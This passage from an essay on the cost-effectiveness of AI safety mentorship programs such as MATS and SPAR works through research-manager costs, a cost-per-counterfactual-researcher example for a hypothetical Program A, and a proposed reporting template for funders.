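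The added support is still valuable, but it belongs in a different part of the formula from saved mentor hours, because it can raise the number of counterfactual researchers or the amount of research that trainees give back. Mentors may be unable to give some of this support themselves. MATS has observed that trainees are sometimes reluctant to tell mentors about problems, because mentors decide which trainees to endorse for the extension. When MATS first tried research management, the mentor Ethan Perez said that the notes from the managers' check-ins provided almost all the value of his own individual check-ins.

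In Program A, a research manager who spends 15 hours on each trainee adds $1,635 in cash costs and, at the reported rate, saves about three mentor hours. If mentor time is priced at $350 an hour and the counterfactual rate stays at 5 percent, the cost per counterfactual researcher rises from $270,000 to $281,700. If the manager's support raises the rate to 6 percent, the cost falls to $234,750. An increase to just over 5.2 percent would be enough to offset the manager's net cost. A program would need several thousand trainees to detect a change that small, so a funder will have to judge whether it is plausible.

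Kairos plans to try something like this soon by hiring dedicated research managers for SPAR to support newer or less experienced mentors. These mentors' hours are cheaper, so saving their time is worth less, but they and their mentees may learn more from the help than experienced mentors and their mentees would. SPAR could estimate the managers' effect by assigning them to a random half of its new mentors for one round, then comparing the two halves on mentees' later jobs and mentors' logs.

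Research managers may also become scarce. Two in five winter mentors who had a research manager thought the manager could use more research experience, and people with that experience could be doing research. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the field's biggest shortage had shifted from researchers to generalists, who run and build organisations. If good research managers are hard to replace, their pay understates the cost of their time for the same reason a mentor's salary can. Anyone who prices mentors' time at its research value should at least test a price above $109 for managers' time.

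### A reporting template

Programs could make these comparisons much easier by publishing a dozen figures for each cohort. The last column fills in the template for Program A, using the same rate for displaced research as the earlier example that showed a net loss.

| Item | What to report | Program A |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Cohort, dates, and whose costs the estimate counts | One 2026 round, whole field |
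| Trainees | Number admitted and number who finished | 100 and 90 |
| Cash per trainee | Average and marginal cost, with any extension shown separately | $3,000 average, $1,000 marginal |
| Mentor hours per trainee | Total by activity and by mentors' seniority, from logs if possible | 30, of which 24 from junior mentors |
| Research manager hours per trainee | Hours and full hourly cost, already included in cash | None |
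| Displaced research per trainee | Research lost, less the help trainees returned | 12.5 hours |
| Placements | Research jobs a year later, with offers from before the program listed separately | 12, of which 3 offers came before |
| Counterfactual rate | Best estimate, range and method | 5% (1.6% to 10%), from career histories |
| Price of a lost research hour | Low, working and high values, and their source | $150, $350 and $700 |
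| Cost per counterfactual researcher | Result at each price | $97,500, $147,500 and $235,000 |

The counterfactual rate is the hardest entry to estimate, but it is also the easiest to improve before a program starts. A program could ask every applicant what she will do if rejected, then check a year later what the rejected applicants near the cut-off actually did. This would give a better estimate than asking successful alumni what they would have done without the program. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, so it has more than enough rejected applicants to follow.

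Funders should ask for the hours and the counterfactual range even when a program can't supply the rest. They can then apply their own hour price and compute the break-even against the next program on their list. They should also add the share of the mentors' salaries that they already pay through other grants, which a program can't fill in. If a funder pays half of a mentor's $150 an hour, it already spends $45,000 on the 600 mentor hours Program A uses for each counterfactual researcher, three-quarters of the $60,000 in the program's budget.
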